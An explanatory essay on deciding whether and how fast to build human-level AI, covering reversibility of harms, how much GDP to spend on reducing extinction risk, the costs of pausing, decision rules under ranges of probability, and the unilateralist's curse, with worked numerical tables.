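At a 40% chance of harm, using AI everywhere loses 2 on average in the first period. But if society can withdraw AI once it discovers the harm, the second period adds a 60% chance of gaining 10, so the expected total is +4. If it can't, the second period also adds a 40% chance of losing another 20, and the expected total is −4.

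In the irreversible case, an optimist who gives harm a 30% chance should start by using AI in only part of the economy, to learn more before committing fully. A pessimist who gives harm a 35% chance should do the same instead of refusing AI altogether.

Gans mainly considers harms such as misinformation and job losses, which governments could respond to after seeing the damage. His argument is much weaker for loss of control or extinction, because the first clear evidence of harm could come too late for governments to respond. A sensible policy may therefore be to release systems quickly when their worst plausible harm is limited and reversible, and to require testing before release when it isn't.

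### Spending to change the odds

People can also change the probability of a bad outcome instead of only waiting to learn it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a scenario based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, with figures meant as illustrations rather than estimates. At full speed, AI would go from automating coding to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped that risk, the chance would fall to about 40%. If AI is worth +100 without a catastrophe and −100 with one, the regulation would raise its expected net impact from −50 to about +20.

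In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that advanced AI is coming and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. He starts by noting that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. At the usual value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

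Jones's main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and the first full year's GDP spent would remove half of the removable part. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. It was zero in a third of them, either because the risk was tiny or because spending did little to reduce it.

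However, the figures in the main example seem inconsistent. At $10 million per life, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth about $33,000 per person, but spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. The model appears to compare one year's cost with the benefit of ten years' spending. If the formula counted all ten years of cost, the best amount to spend would be zero at a 1% risk, rise above zero at a risk of about 2.4%, and reach 15.8% of GDP at a risk of 10%.

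Very large spending therefore seems justified only if the risk is closer to 10% than to 1%, or if we give some weight to future generations. Jones also considers counting one future generation of the same size as the present population, which triples the value at stake. With all ten years' costs included, that would justify spending about 3% of GDP even at a 1% risk.

The general argument doesn't depend on this one model. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, also conclude that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Their argument uses standard cost-benefit analysis and doesn't rely on the welfare of people in the distant future.

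### The case against waiting

Delay can do more harm than good. In Bostrom's timing model, people die each year before they can benefit, and if safety research is very slow, launching immediately is the best choice even when the risk is high. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, points out that delaying an action often gradually reduces its benefits and sometimes means missing the opportunity altogether. Delay helps only if people will know more later or the action will become better.

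The next table shows how this depends on a person's initial optimism. In it, AI is worth +100 if it is good and −100 if it is bad. Each year of waiting lowers the value of the good outcome by 5 points, and waiting is certain to reveal whether AI is good or bad.

| Chance that AI is good | Value of building it now | Value of learning the sign first, before the cost of waiting | Longest worthwhile wait |
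|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50 | 20 years |
| 80% | 60 | 80 | 5 years |
| 90% | 80 | 90 | 2.2 years |
| 95% | 90 | 95 | 1.1 years |

If waiting had only a 50% chance of revealing whether AI would be good or bad, someone who thought it was 80% likely to be good should wait at most two and a half years. So two people can agree about the value of information and still disagree about a five-year pause.

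A pause may also fail to produce the information or safety that would justify it. Companies might spend the time building up computing power. If only the most careful developers stop, a less careful one may build human-level AI first, and the pause could increase the risk.

AI researchers are divided on how fast AI should progress. Portfolio reports that in the December 2024 AI Impacts survey, 34% said faster global progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 29% chose the current speed and 34% chose slower. The share who wanted much slower progress rose from 5% to 9%. The average preference would be close to the current speed, although most respondents wanted something else. They agreed much more about safety research, which 72% wanted to increase, and people who disagree about speed can still agree that society should improve the odds of a good outcome.

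In September 2026, the heads of some leading AI companies called for slower AI development. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to slow down. But ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta didn't think an industry-wide slowdown was necessary. According to the Associated Press, President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

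*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a discussion at that year's World Economic Forum in which the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but worried about whether an international agreement was feasible. The paper suggests surveying American and Chinese experts about the conditions under which development could safely continue. Agreeing on those conditions in advance would establish what a pause is meant to achieve and when it could end.

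### Whether to use one probability distribution

All these calculations need a probability for each outcome. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves questions whether people can always supply one. She distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about an action's distant consequences.

Helping someone across the road could change when they get home, which children they have and what those children do. The consequences could be enormous, but there is no more reason to expect them to be good than bad. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, and it is reasonable to treat the unknown good and bad effects as cancelling out.

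In complex cluelessness, people have specific reasons to expect both large benefits and large harms, and don't know how to weigh those reasons against each other. Human-level AI fits this description because there are arguments that it will speed up medical research and arguments that it will help someone seize power, and these arguments aren't symmetric. Giving each side a 50% probability would assume a balance that the evidence doesn't support.

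One response is to use a range of probabilities. Suppose someone thinks AI will be worth either +100 or −100, and that the chance of +100 could reasonably be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The expected value of AI then lies between −40 and +40.

An expected value somewhere between −40 and +40 is different from an expected value of exactly zero. If it were exactly zero, adding a certain benefit of 1 would make building AI the better choice. Adding the same benefit to the range only moves its limits to −39 and +41, so it remains unclear whether building AI is the better choice.

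Decision rules for ranges can lead to different choices. The table compares building AI now, never building it, and doing research first. The research shows whether the net impact would be positive or negative, but its expense and delay reduce the payoff by 35 whatever the result.

| Option | Expected value if AI is 30% likely to be good | Expected value if AI is 70% likely to be good |
|---|---|---|
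| Build now | −40 | +40 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 |
| Research first | −5 | +35 |

- A rule that chooses the option with the best worst case favours never building AI.
- A rule that chooses the option with the best best case favours building it now.
- A rule that gives the worst and best cases equal weight favours research, with a score of 15 compared with 0 for the others.
- A rule that minimises the largest possible regret also favours research, which is never more than 5 worse than the best option. Each of the others could be 40 worse.
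- A rule that rejects an option only if another is better at every probability in the range allows all three.

If research lowered the payoff by 10 instead of 35, its expected value would be between 20 and 60, and it would beat both other options at every probability in the range. People can therefore agree on what to do without agreeing on a probability. They can first look for a policy that is better at every probability in the range, and debate how to choose only if there isn't one.

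Critics of ranges reply that people still have to choose, and that continuing on the current path is also a choice. Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) argues for single probabilities. Suppose one bet pays $15 if AI is good and loses $10 if it isn't, and another reverses the payments. Someone who puts the probability that AI is good at 30% to 70%, and judges each bet by the least favorable probability in that range, would refuse each bet on its own, even though accepting both guarantees a $5 profit.

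A person who knows that both bets are coming can avoid this mistake by judging them together. But probability ranges can still lead to poor choices when people make decisions one at a time, as governments often do. A range also needs a lower and an upper limit, and limits of 30% and 70% may be no easier to justify than a single estimate of 50%.

### When one actor can decide for everyone

So far, the decision-maker could be a single person or government, but in practice several companies and countries may each be able to build human-level AI, and it will be built if any one of them goes ahead. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) describes the resulting problem. If several well-meaning actors each estimate whether an action is good, the most optimistic one will decide for all of them, and that actor is more likely than the others to have overestimated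 the action's value.

Suppose the true net impact of going ahead is −1. Each actor's estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, and each actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. Any one actor then has a 16% chance of getting the sign wrong.

| Number of actors | Chance that at least one goes ahead | Chance that a majority favours going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
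| 3 | 40% | 7% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% |
| 11 | 85% | 0.4% |

As the number of actors grows, a majority vote becomes more reliable, but unilateral action becomes more dangerous, even if no actor is reckless. An actor that is more optimistic than the others should treat their caution as evidence that it may be wrong, and hold back unless it has a good reason to think it knows more than they do.

As with other forecasters, the actors' errors are probably correlated. If their errors were identical, adding more actors would not increase the danger, but a majority vote would not reduce it either. Competition makes the problem worse, since a company that thinks the technology is harmful may still build it if it expects a less careful rival to do so otherwise.

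The opposite problem arises when every actor has a veto, because the most pessimistic actor then decides for everyone. If a technology's true net impact is +1 and three actors must all agree to it, there is a 40% chance that at least one wrongly blocks it. An international agreement that let any one country prolong a pause would have this weakness, and a majority rule would reduce it.
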